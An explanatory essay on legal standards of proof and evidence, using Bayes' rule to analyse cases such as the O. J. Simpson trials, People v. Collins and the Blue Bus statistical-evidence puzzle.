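# Evidence in court and in everyday belief, and why weak arguments can win many followers

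## What a standard of proof is and how evidence is weighed

A standard of proof sets how strongly evidence must support a claim before a court may act on it. Criminal courts in common-law countries, whose legal systems grew out of English law, convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil courts, which handle disputes such as those over contracts and injuries, usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Outside the courtroom, the rules are looser and people seldom state them. Historians accept some events on the word of a single ancient writer, experimental scientists want a result that others can repeat, and most people will believe a friend about most things. The same evidence may therefore satisfy one audience but not another, without either making a mistake.

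The everyday phrase "standard of evidence" can mean four things. The first is the standard of proof proper, or how strongly the evidence must support a claim. The second is the burden of proof, one side's duty to meet that standard or lose. The third is admissibility, or whether a court's rules allow it to consider the evidence at all. The fourth is completeness, or how much of the evidence that a fair inquiry should find has reached the court. Someone who complains that there was "no evidence" against a defendant may mean that the evidence was weak, that the judge kept it from the jury, or that nobody looked for it.

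### How strong the evidence must be

A friend who sometimes fails to turn up promises to meet you for a beer at seven. Lewis Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), uses this case to show how far apart the two main standards lie. You can think it more likely than not that the friend will come, which would satisfy a civil court, and still have reasonable doubts, which would prevent a criminal conviction. (Courts have declined to put a number on reasonable doubt.)

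Criminal and civil courts use different standards of proof because their mistakes do different kinds of harm. A criminal court can punish an innocent person or free a guilty one, and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better "that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". In a civil claim for money, a mistake against one side is no worse than a mistake against the other. Lord Leggatt (2023), in *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, a speech he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, pointed out that the claimant has a right to the money if his facts are true, and the defendant has a right to keep it if they are false. Fairness therefore requires the two sides to share the risk of error about equally.

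American law also has a standard between preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, and proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal one. Chief Justice Warren Burger (1979) explained its purpose in *Addington v. Texas*. Texas wanted to hold Frank Addington in a state mental hospital indefinitely. Addington conceded that he was ill but denied that he was dangerous. He asked for proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance would be enough to commit him. Burger reasoned that loss of liberty is too serious for the patient to share the risk of a mistake equally with the state, but that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the criminal standard might keep many people from treatment they badly need. He therefore chose the middle standard, which most states call "clear and convincing" evidence. He also admitted that no study had directly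 tested how jurors understand these phrases, and guessed that they understand the two extremes better than the middle.

| Standard | Typical use | What happens if the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds for suspicion | Police stop and search in the UK | The police may not search |
| Preponderance of the evidence, or balance of probabilities | Most civil claims | The claim fails and the defendant owes nothing |
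| Clear and convincing evidence | In the US, commitment to a mental hospital and some fraud claims | The state may not confine the patient; the fraud claim fails |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | The court acquits |

### Who loses when the evidence falls short

The last column of the table depends on the burden of proof, which falls on the prosecution in criminal trials and usually on the claimant in civil cases. Leggatt thinks the burden matters mainly when the evidence is too thin or too unclear to support a finding either way. It could also break a tie between two equally probable stories, but he finds it hard to imagine a judge measuring evidence that finely.

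His main example is the *Popi M*, a ship that sank suddenly in deep water in the Mediterranean, in near-perfect weather, after the sea poured into its engine room. The owners suggested that it had struck a submarine, and they claimed on an insurance policy that covered perils of the sea. The insurers blamed wear and tear, which the policy did not cover. The trial judge found the submarine explanation highly improbable, but he thought he could virtually rule out the insurers' explanation too, so he felt driven to accept the submarine on the balance of probabilities. In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed him. He had overlooked the option of holding that the owners had not proved their case.

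Courts need a default rule like this because, as Ross notes, a trial cannot end in "maybe". The court must decide whether a child at risk stays with the family, or whether an election result stands. Lord Hoffmann, in *In re B (Children)* (2008), compared the law to a binary system with only the values 0 and 1. If the party with the burden of proof fails to meet it, the value is 0 and the court treats the fact as not having happened.

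That rule governs what the court does next and doesn't bind anyone's private opinion. A private person has no deadline for a verdict and may suspend judgement for as long as the evidence stays unclear, even for good. People sometimes misread a court's 0 as a finding that the claim was false. "Not proved" means only that the evidence fell short of the standard, whereas disproving a claim takes evidence that it is false. Ross imagines a climber who will attempt a dangerous mountain only if the chance of dry weather is above 90%. A forecast with a 15% chance of rain would fail his test, even though rain would be unlikely. Similarly, an acquittal is compatible with anything from obvious innocence to strong suspicion.

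Some legal systems have tried to give the public more information through their verdicts. Scottish courts long had a third verdict, "not proven", which freed the accused just as "not guilty" did, though the Scottish Government was seeking to abolish it when Ross wrote. Israeli courts can acquit "on the basis of doubt", and a person acquitted this way may have a weaker right to compensation for false imprisonment.

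### What a court may hear

In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a police commissioner who tells a friend in confidence that a man named Wulky Wilkinsen runs organised crime in their city. The commissioner's word is evidence, since the friend would be foolish to go and insult Wilkinsen after hearing it, but no court would imprison Wilkinsen on that word alone. Yudkowsky's reason for the difference is that if a commissioner's word were enough to jail people, the first prisoners might mostly be real crime bosses, but over time the power would attract corruption, the real bosses would hide more carefully, and a growing share of the prisoners would be innocent.

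Lawyers would also object that repeating the commissioner's words in court to prove that Wilkinsen runs the rackets is hearsay. The US Federal Rules of Evidence, in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), define hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. The committee that drafted the rules explained that witnesses should ideally speak under oath, in front of the people who will decide the case, and subject to cross-examination. The commissioner has met none of these conditions. Nobody has asked him how he knows, whether an informer told him, or whether he and Wilkinsen have quarrelled. James Fitzjames Stephen, the Victorian lawyer who drafted India's Evidence Act, feared that hearsay would "open a wide door to fraud" and leave everyone at the mercy of liars whom no one could test.

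The tip may still be worth something to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* records that even Stephen thought a policeman would be negligent to ignore hearsay. The American drafting committee conceded that much evidence that fails its three conditions "may be inherently superior" to much that meets them, and it left many exceptions to the ban on hearsay. Under Rule 1101, in the University of Iowa's *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)*, most of the evidence rules also do not apply when a judge issues a search warrant, considers bail or passes sentence. A judge may therefore consider a tip when deciding whether the police can search Wilkinsen's house, although the jury at his trial would never hear it.

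Whether excluding evidence helps courts find the truth is an open question. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted courts to hear nearly all relevant evidence, leaving out only what was superfluous or would cause too much delay, expense or vexation. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that because the people judging are fallible, a blunt rule can produce fewer errors overall than case-by-case judgement, even if it sometimes excludes good evidence. His argument depends on a prediction about error rates that nobody has strong data to support. The case for exclusion seems firmer where it rests on fairness to the accused and on the incentives of officials. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the commissioner's whisper is believable partly because it cannot put anyone in prison, and that he would have more reason to lie if courts began to act on such whispers.

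Other institutions restrict evidence for their own purposes. Yudkowsky describes science as a pool of generalisations that anyone can retest without trusting an authority. The life of Alexander the Great is not scientific knowledge by that rule, because we know about it through writers such as Plutarch, whose accounts nobody can fully check. It is still reasonable to believe that Alexander existed.

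### How complete the evidence is

A case can look strong because some of the evidence is missing. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes observed that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but either way gives it "a more substantial basis". Leggatt illustrates this with a jar of 100 marbles, each black or white. Someone draws 20 at random and gets 13 black and 7 white. A larger draw of 70 gives 40 black and 30 white. The black share is lower in the second draw, at 57% rather than 65%, but that draw is better evidence that most of the marbles are black.

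Leggatt goes on to say, wrongly, that a black majority is less probable after the larger draw. If every mixture of colours was equally likely at the start, a black majority is a little over 90% probable after the small draw and about 98% probable after the large one. His example shows that a bigger random sample can strengthen a conclusion even when the percentage of black marbles drawn falls, but not that completeness and probability are moving in opposite directions.

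Keynes's point still holds despite the slip, and it matters more in court than with marbles because each side in a dispute chooses which evidence to show, whereas marbles are drawn at random. If a party withholds relevant documents, a court may infer that they would have hurt that party's case. In the *Popi M* litigation, the best evidence was at the bottom of the sea, and although no one was to blame for its absence, the judge still had too little evidence to support a finding.

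### Bayes' rule and a worked example

How far should a piece of evidence move anyone's opinion? Probability theory answers with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1 in 100 is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule in this form:

*posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds*

The prior odds express the prior probability, which is how likely the claim is before one counts the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a criminal left type A blood at the scene, the accused has type A, and so do half of all possible suspects. A match is certain if he is guilty and has a probability of one half if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If only a quarter of the suspects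 had type A, the ratio would be 4. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's belief in the claim.

Suppose, using invented figures, that you gave Wilkinsen a 1 in 100 chance of being the kingpin before the commissioner's tip, and that the commissioner is 20 times more likely to name him if he is the kingpin than if he is not. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 20 gives 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. That is ample reason to be polite to Wilkinsen. The tip is inadmissible in court, and even if it were admitted, it would be far too weak to convict him.

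The result depends heavily on the prior probability. If you had started at 1 in 10,000, the same tip would have raised the probability only to about 1 in 500.

Next, a bookkeeper who has never spoken to the commissioner tells you that she has seen the gang's accounts and that Wilkinsen runs it. If her word also has a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds rise from 20:99 to 400:99, and the probability rises to about 80%. The second person might instead be the commissioner's deputy, who is only passing on what his chief told him. He would repeat the story whether or not it was true, so once you have counted the commissioner's word, the deputy's likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%. You can multiply the two ratios only if the items of evidence are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the claim was true, learning one item would not change how likely you were to get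 the other. Ten people who all heard the same rumour from one man add nothing to his word, though they can feel like ten witnesses.

A Los Angeles prosecutor ignored this condition when he tried Janet and Malcolm Collins, who matched a description of the robbers in a 1964 robbery. He asked a college mathematician to assume a frequency for each of six features, including a beard (1 in 10), a moustache (1 in 4) and a yellow convertible (1 in 10), and to multiply them. The result was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968. The features were not independent, since men with beards often have moustaches too, and the prosecutor had no reliable source for the frequencies. Even a correct figure would not have made guilt nearly certain. If the prior probability of guilt had been 1 in 6 million, the match would have raised it to only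 about two in three.

Judges seldom do such sums, and some object to them in principle. Lord Justice Toulson wrote in 2013 that one cannot properly speak of a 25% chance that something has happened, since it either has or has not. Leggatt answers that if two coins have already landed out of your sight, the probability for you that both show heads is 25%. He agrees, though, that in most cases a percentage makes a rough judgement look more precise than it is. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe raised a harder problem for criminal trials. A juror who starts from some definite probability of guilt seems to be abandoning the presumption of innocence, but a juror who starts from zero can never become more convinced of guilt, because any number times zero is zero. For these reasons, Bayes' rule is poorly suited to producing verdicts, though it is much better for showing why one argument deserves more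 weight than another.

### Strong arguments and persuasive arguments

An argument is weak if its evidence is almost as probable when its conclusion is false as when it is true, so that its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It is strong if the ratio is far above 1, and persuasive if it changes many hearers' minds. A persuasive argument may be strong or weak.

An example from the legal scholar Ronald Allen shows how easily a weak argument can pass for a strong one. The accused drove to a town on the day of a murder there. Prosecutors say he went to kill; he says he went to visit his mother. Both accounts include the drive, so it does not help decide between them. It could still sound damning in a prosecutor's closing speech, because the story of the murder begins with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal evidence cites psychological research which found that jurors fit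 the evidence into a story rather than weighing items one at a time, as Bayes' rule would have them do. As they lean towards a verdict, they often revise their view of earlier evidence to suit it.

How strongly the drive counts as evidence also depends on the other side's explanation. If the accused had claimed to be at home all day, proof of the drive would badly damage his defense. A listener who never asks for the other side's explanation can't judge the likelihood ratio, however convincing the story is. A weak argument also doesn't show that its conclusion is false. The man who drove to see his mother may have killed someone that afternoon, but the prosecutor would need different evidence to prove it.

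## O. J. Simpson: acquitted of murder, held liable for the deaths

Someone stabbed Nicole Brown Simpson and her friend Ronald Goldman to death outside her home in Los Angeles on the night of June 12, 1994. A criminal jury acquitted her ex-husband, the former American football star O. J. Simpson, of both murders in October 1995. In February 1997, a second jury in the civil lawsuits brought by the victims' families held him liable for the deaths and awarded the families $33.5 million.

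*Rufo v. Simpson* (Vogel, 2001), the appeal court's opinion upholding the civil judgment, summarised the physical evidence. DNA tests matched drops of blood at the scene to Simpson. His car contained his blood and that of both victims. A left-hand glove was at the scene, and the matching right-hand glove, found on a path beside his house, had blood from all three people on it. Simpson's lawyers suggested that police officers had planted some of the evidence or carelessly contaminated it.

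Both verdicts can be right. The criminal jury had to acquit unless the prosecution had proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. According to NewsHour's *Simpson Civil Case Goes to Jury* (1997), the civil jury first had to decide whether a preponderance of the evidence showed that Simpson had wilfully or wrongfully caused Goldman's death. If the evidence made his guilt 80% probable, for example, it met the civil standard but not the criminal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that Simpson "did not kill his wife" according to the criminal standard but did according to the civil one. This is misleading, because the criminal jury found only that the prosecution had not proved that he killed her.

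The lawsuits did not break the constitutional rule against prosecuting someone twice for the same offence. Courts do not apply that rule to civil suits, as The Spokesman-Review's *Civil Trial Left Many Puzzled* (1997) explained.

### What else changed between the trials

The civil jury heard different evidence from the criminal jury, so the Simpson case is an imperfect illustration of the two standards of proof, though a popular one. Simpson used his constitutional right not to testify at his criminal trial. In the civil trial, the families' lawyers could compel him to testify, and he spent four days on the stand. He denied ever hitting his ex-wife, although two witnesses said they had seen him do it. In the Los Angeles Times' *What They Said*, jury foreman Jack Herlihy called this the "bottom line" and said that once the jurors thought Simpson was lying, "it went downhill from there".

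The civil jury also saw new evidence about shoes. The killer had left footprints from size-12 Bruno Maglis, a rare Italian make, and an FBI expert testified that American shops had sold only 299 pairs in that size, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Expert Says Simpson Wore Bruno Maglis in Photo*. Simpson swore that he would never have worn such ugly shoes. Months after the acquittal, a photograph surfaced that seemed to show him wearing them. His side called an expert who thought it was probably a forgery, but then 30 more pictures appeared, apparently taken by a second photographer at the same football game, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jurors View Newfound Simpson Shoe Photos*. Because so few men owned these shoes, Simpson was far more likely to own a pair if he was the killer than if he was not.

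The civil jury did not hear some of the evidence that had helped Simpson in 1995. The microbiologist John Gerdes had told the criminal jury that the police DNA laboratory was the worst of 23 he had visited. The civil judge limited him to problems with specific samples from the case, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Testimony on Lab Barred by Judge*. The judge also excluded the earlier testimony of Mark Fuhrman, the detective whose racism had badly damaged the prosecution. Fuhrman did not appear at the civil trial, and the families had never been able to cross-examine him.

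The juries also differed. Nine of the criminal jurors were African American, while Maclean's (1997) counted no black jurors on the civil jury and one of mixed race. A criminal conviction required all twelve votes, but nine were enough in the civil case. That looser rule can't explain the finding of liability, since the civil jurors were unanimous. It did matter for the $25 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, because two jurors voted against those amounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who They Are*.

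Some of the civil jurors were also much surer than the civil standard required. One told reporters that the families had made it "more likely than not" that Simpson was there that night, but two others said they were 100% certain. Those two would presumably have voted to convict him of murder on the same evidence. So although the different standards of proof make the two verdicts compatible, they may not be why the verdicts differed.

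### Deriving a threshold from the cost of mistakes

How sure should a criminal court be before it convicts? One answer, which the legal scholar John Kaplan helped to develop in the 1960s, starts from the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the defendant is guilty. If the court convicts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of convicting is (1 − *p*) times the cost of convicting an innocent person. If the court acquits, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of acquitting a guilty one. The court should convict when acquitting has the higher expected cost, which is the same as saying:

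*p / (1 − p) > cost of convicting an innocent person / cost of acquitting a guilty one*

The left side is the odds of guilt. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the right side is 1 and the court should act on any probability above 50%, which is the civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is 9 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the odds must be better than 9 to 1, which is a probability above 90%. If it is 10 times as bad, the probability must be above 10/11, or about 91%.

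Suppose again that the evidence makes Simpson's guilt 80% probable, and count the harm of wrongly acquitting him as 1. If wrongly convicting him is 9 times as bad, convicting him has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and acquitting him 0.8, so the criminal court should acquit. In the civil case, where the two mistakes are equally bad, holding him liable has an expected harm of 0.2 and finding him not liable 0.8, so the court should hold him liable.

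This derivation leaves out the benefits of correct verdicts, which a fuller version would include. It also assumes a figure for how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, and people disagree about that figure. The philosopher Larry Laudan has questioned the usual view that convicting the innocent is much worse.

### Blackstone's ratio

Blackstone's remark about ten guilty persons is the best-known attempt to set the ratio, but other English lawyers chose different figures. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, note that the fifteenth-century judge John Fortescue preferred twenty to one and the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale five to one. If we read each figure as a ratio of costs, it implies a threshold:

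| Cost of a wrongful conviction, relative to a wrongful acquittal | Convict when the probability of guilt is above |
|---|---|
| 1 (the civil case) | 50% |
| 5 (Hale) | about 83% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 10 (Blackstone) | about 91% |
| 20 (Fortescue) | about 95% |

The number of guilty people a court frees for each innocent person it convicts depends on which cases come to court as well as on its threshold for conviction. A threshold of about 90% therefore doesn't guarantee a ratio of nine or ten to one, and Blackstone's ratio is not a prediction of results. Suppose a court convicts above 90% and its probabilities are accurate. One year it tries 100 people whose guilt is 95% probable and 100 whose guilt is 50% probable. It should expect to convict 5 innocent people and free 50 guilty ones, a ratio of ten to one. The next year, with the same threshold, it tries 1,000 people at 99% and 100 people at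 10%. It should expect to convict 10 innocent people and free 10 guilty ones, a ratio of one to one. The real totals could differ from these expected figures through luck or because jurors misjudged the probabilities.

A high threshold also increases the total number of mistakes. If a court acquits 100 defendants who are each 80% likely to be guilty, it frees about 80 guilty people. Convicting all 100 would punish about 20 innocent people. To make the fewest mistakes, a court would convict whenever guilt was more than 50% likely. Under Blackstone's principle, the extra mistakes are acceptable because convicting an innocent person is so much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

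If the threshold for conviction depends on the ratio between the harm of convicting an innocent person and the harm of freeing a guilty one, it should rise with the seriousness of the charge only when the first harm grows faster than the second. Both harms are greater for murder than for petty theft. Legal scholars dispute whether the first grows faster, and American law applies the same standard to every crime regardless.

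### How judges and jurors put a number on the standard

The derivation gives the number a court should use if it accepts a certain cost ratio. Researchers have been asking for over fifty years what numbers judges and jurors actually have in mind.

In *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Simon and Mahan (1971) asked American trial judges, 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students how likely guilt would have to be, on a scale from 0 to 10, before they would convict. The judges answered by post. The jurors and students listened to a recording of a homicide trial and deliberated in small groups before filling in a questionnaire. The judges and students both averaged 8.9, and the jurors averaged 7.9. The jurors' answers varied widely, with 25 of the 69 requiring a 10 and 11 willing to convict at 5 or less.

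In 2004 an appeal court in Washington, D.C., relied partly on the judges' answers in Simon and Mahan when it reversed a finding of guilt by two votes to one. A woman had identified a boy as one of the men who robbed her, and put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. There was no other evidence against him. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), which recounts the case, says that roughly a third of the judges surveyed set the threshold for conviction at 100%, a third at 90 or 95%, and a third at 80%. The appeal court concluded that few judges, if any, would convict at 80%, and that all of them would think 70% inadequate.

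The survey does not support either conclusion. In Simon and Mahan's figures, 31% of the judges answered 10, 32% answered 9 or 9.5, 6% answered 8.5, and 31% answered 8 or lower. Nearly a third would have convicted at 80%, and about 8% at 70%. The court also treated the woman's confidence as the probability that the boy was guilty. A confident witness can be wrong, and she had already told police with certainty that an earlier group of suspects were not the robbers. The survey was a poor reason to reverse the finding, though reversing it may still have been right, since her word was the whole case.

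Later surveys of judges found similar averages. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports an average of 90.3% in a 1982 survey of 195 federal judges and 90.1% in its own survey of 124 judges, mostly from state courts. The judges in its own survey filled in the form at training conferences between 2007 and 2012, so they were not a random sample. Still, three groups of judges over four decades averaged close to 90%, the figure scholars usually assume.

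Judges and jurors disagree much more about the civil standard. The judges Simon and Mahan surveyed took a preponderance of the evidence to mean a probability a little over 50%, which is the legal meaning, but the median juror said 75%. For a criminal conviction, the same jurors' median was 86%. If Simpson's jurors thought similarly, the standards his two juries applied were closer together than the legal standards are.

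People may also apply a lower threshold than the one they name. Magnussen, Eilertsen and colleagues (2013), in *The Probability of Guilt in Criminal Cases*, showed videos of witness statements to members of the public, police officers and legal professionals, and compared each person's estimate of guilt with their vote. Most of the members of the public and police officers would convict once they thought guilt more than 60% probable. Magnussen and colleagues suggest that people try to get the individual case right and do not think about how many innocent people would be convicted under such a rule in the long run.

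Participants in those experiments received no instructions about the standard of proof, and their verdicts didn't send anyone to prison. Deliberation also raised the threshold to near the one trial judges used. But missing instructions don't fully explain the low figure. In a 1996 experiment by Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick, 480 adults eligible for jury service sat on six-person mock juries that received various instructions on reasonable doubt. On average, they put the prosecution's burden at 61%.

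Simon and Mahan's participants also wanted a higher probability of guilt before convicting someone of a more serious crime, although the law applies the same standard of proof to all crimes. The median juror wanted 95% for murder and 75% for petty larceny. Judges' answers varied much less, from 92% for murder to 87% for petty larceny.

### Why courts refuse to name a number

Although the answers are so scattered, courts have nearly always refused to give jurors a number, such as 90%, above which to convict. When Rita Simon asked judges whether jurors should estimate a probability and let the court turn it into a verdict, more than 90% preferred the existing system. They said that percentages cannot capture everything that goes into a finding of guilt and that jurors already understand the standard. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1988 that numerical probabilities help in gambling and scientific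 research but are unlikely to help a jury. His court warned the same year that even attempts to define reasonable doubt in words only "muddy the water". Laurence Tribe feared that jurors given a formula would see their role as mechanical and forget that they were judging a person.

Pi and colleagues find it inconsistent that courts quote Blackstone's ratio, which seems to imply a number, but refuse to let jurors hear that number. The Indiana Supreme Court approved such a refusal as early as 1887. Without a number, one defendant may go to prison and another go free on the same evidence because their jurors understood "reasonable doubt" differently.

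The surveys undermine the claim that jurors already understand the standard. There is also some evidence that numbers would change how they vote. In experiments by Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton in 1985, mock jurors acquitted more often when the standard was given as a higher percentage (51%, 71% or 91%), but changing its verbal definition made no difference. Posner's objection holds up better. Jurors given a figure of 90% would know how sure they had to be, but not how to work out whether a bloody glove and a detective of doubtful credibility add up to 85% or 95%. Some philosophers go further and deny that a high probability of guilt is enough for a conviction.

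### What an acquittal tells an onlooker

A juror who puts the probability of guilt at 80% and takes the criminal standard to be 90% must vote to acquit, although she thinks the defendant is four times as likely to be guilty as innocent. She can later say that he probably did it without contradicting her vote. If all twelve jurors agree with her, the public will hear the same "not guilty" verdict as if all twelve had thought he was innocent.

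Anise Aschenbach seems to have been a real juror of this kind. The Simpson jury's first vote was ten to two for acquittal, and Deseret News' *Lack of Evidence Swayed O.J. Jury* (1995) identified her as one of the two. She then joined the others. Her daughter told ABC that Aschenbach had said by phone, "I think he probably did do it", but that there wasn't enough evidence, because of Fuhrman. This account, reported in The Spokesman-Review's *O.J. Probably Guilty, Juror Said*, is second-hand, but it fits what Aschenbach later said in public.

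An acquittal is still some evidence of innocence, because juries presumably acquit innocent people more often than guilty ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that they acquit 90% of innocent defendants and 30% of guilty ones. An acquittal is then three times as likely if the defendant is innocent. Someone who had thought guilt 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1) should lower that to about 57% (odds of 4 to 3). This calculation applies to someone who knows little about the trial. Someone who watched all of it and has already allowed for the weaknesses in the prosecution's case that troubled the jury should change their estimate much less, since the verdict adds little to what they know.

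The verdict is also less informative if the jurors had other reasons for it. About twenty years later, another Simpson juror, Carrie Bess, said in a documentary that the acquittal was "payback" for the acquittal of the police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a black motorist. She thought that 90% of the jurors felt the same way, according to Lewis in *O.J. Simpson's Not-Guilty Verdict was ‘Payback’ for Rodney King, Says Juror*. Bess can speak for her own motives, but her estimate for the others is a guess, and jurors who spoke to the press in 1995 mostly talked about missing evidence and unconvincing witnesses.

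### What the public believed

Public opinion about Simpson's guilt was divided by race before either trial began. The day after the civil verdict, Gallup's *Civil Trial Didn't Alter Public's View Of Simpson Case* found that the division had barely changed since 1994. It had narrowed by 2014, according to YouGov's *There is now much more agreement between blacks and whites* and a CNN poll from the same year. Fox News' opinion article *20 years later, the real verdict on O.J. Simpson* gives the CNN figures.

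| Poll | White respondents who thought him guilty | Black respondents who thought him guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July 1994 | 66% | 24% |
| Gallup, February 1997 | 71% | 28% |
| CNN, 2014, in Fox News | 89% | 53% |
| YouGov, 2014 | 82% | about 50% |

The questions differed slightly; Gallup and YouGov, for example, counted people who thought him "probably" guilty. In a *Washington Post* poll taken between the two periods, 40% of black respondents still believed Simpson innocent, down from 71% in 1995, with a margin of error of eight points (UPI, 2007).

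Some people did distinguish between whether Simpson was guilty and whether the prosecution had proved it. In a CBS poll just after the acquittal, white respondents thought him guilty by six to one. Yet in a Gallup poll the same month, 42% of white respondents said the criminal jury had made the right decision. Unless one of the polls was badly wrong, many white Americans thought both that he had done it and that the jury was right to acquit him. By the spring of 1996, the share of white respondents who said the jury was right had fallen to 24%.

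Trust in the police probably explains part of the racial gap. Suppose for simplicity that the glove beside Simpson's house would certainly be there if he was guilty, and would otherwise be there only if the police had planted it. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000 for a person who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the police would plant a glove, and 10 for a person who sees a 1 in 10 chance. If both began by thinking Simpson 20% likely to be guilty, the glove raises the first person's estimate to over 99% and the second's to about 71%, which is enough for a civil judgment but not for a conviction. The rest of the physical evidence would close the gap more slowly than one might expect, because officers who planted one item might have planted others. By contrast, one of the civil jurors who were 100% certain thought nobody could have planted all of the evidence.

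The polls do not show why so many black respondents later changed their minds. By 2014 Simpson was in prison for armed robbery, and about a third of the black respondents in YouGov's poll thought the robbery conviction was more likely a sign that the government had been out to get him.

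## The prisoners in the yard: high probability without proof

A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard. Nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. The state picks one of the hundred at random and charges him with murder, with no other evidence against him. He is 99% likely to be guilty, and judges, on average, put the threshold for conviction at about 90%. Yet most lawyers and philosophers who discuss the case think the court must acquit him.

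The legal scholar Charles Nesson invented this puzzle in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal evidence, his yard held 25 prisoners, 24 of whom attacked. Acquittal is harder to defend when the yard holds 100 prisoners and 99 are guilty. If the state tried all 100, convicting everyone would punish one innocent man, and acquitting everyone would free 99 killers. Even if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, acquitting everyone would do almost ten times as much harm (99 against 10).

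The prosecution has only naked statistical evidence, which shows how common something is in a group but nothing specific about the accused. The same problem arises in civil claims, where a probability just over 50% should be enough to win. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can identify those who paid. Any given spectator is therefore 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. If that were enough, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators, win every case and end up with 1,499 admission fees.

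Laurence Tribe described the best-known example, Blue Bus, in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). A negligently driven blue bus hits someone, and the only evidence of who operated it is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. In later versions, the victim is colour-blind and the Blue Bus Company owns 80% of all buses in town. Either way, the defendant is 80% likely to be responsible, but most lawyers would expect the claim to fail.

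### The real case behind Blue Bus

Tribe based his example on the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, the plaintiff was driving along Main Street in Winthrop when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour and forced her into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the sole franchise for a bus line on that street, but the trial judge directed a verdict for the company. The higher court agreed, because a private or chartered bus could also have used the road. It held that the tribunal must have an "actual belief" in a claim, even if some doubts remain, and that it is not enough that "mathematically the chances somewhat favor" the claim.

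*Smith* is a poor example of naked statistics. As Tribe noted, the plaintiff presented no figures. Her evidence was also more specific than a market share. The company's timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute run that included Main Street. The plaintiff was driving towards Winthrop Highlands at about 1:00 when she met a bus coming the other way. The court listed these facts but did not explain why it gave them so little weight.

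Other American courts have let statistics stand in for evidence about the individual case. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not show which company had made the drug she blamed for her cancer, and the Supreme Court of California allowed her to claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), a man was caught with heroin. About 98% of the heroin in the country had been smuggled in, and the US Supreme Court allowed jurors to infer that his had been too, unless he explained his possession to their satisfaction.

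In *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, Nesson (1979) discussed rules like the one in *Turner*. He argued that the criminal standard does not permit an "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood" to guilt in a particular case. If the statistic is not enough by itself, the defendant's failure to explain has to make up the difference, even though he has a right to stay silent. Nesson also thought that such rules damage the features of a trial that make the public respect its verdict.

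### How mock jurors react

The psychologist Gary Wells tested people's reactions to this kind of evidence in 1992. His participants read about Mrs Prob, a colour-blind woman who was suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus had killed her dog. Only Blue Bus and one competitor, Grey Bus, used the road. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, an undergraduate thesis (Tripp, 2010), describes the different versions of the case. Some participants learned that Blue Bus made up 80% of the traffic on the road. Others learned that an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that his log was right 80% of the time. Both groups gave similar estimates of the probability that Blue Bus was responsible, well above 50%. But few participants who were given the traffic figure found the company liable,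 while those told about the attendant's log were far more likely to do so.

In another version, an investigator took prints of the tyre tracks on the dog. They matched eight of Blue Bus's ten buses and two of Grey Bus's ten. Participants were reluctant to find the company liable here too, which is surprising because the tracks came from the accident itself. A blue bus is four times as likely as a grey one to leave such tracks, and the attendant is four times as likely to write "blue bus" when the bus is blue as when it is grey. Both pieces of evidence therefore have a likelihood ratio of 4 and turn even odds into a probability of 80%. The participants must have been responding to something other than the strength of the evidence.

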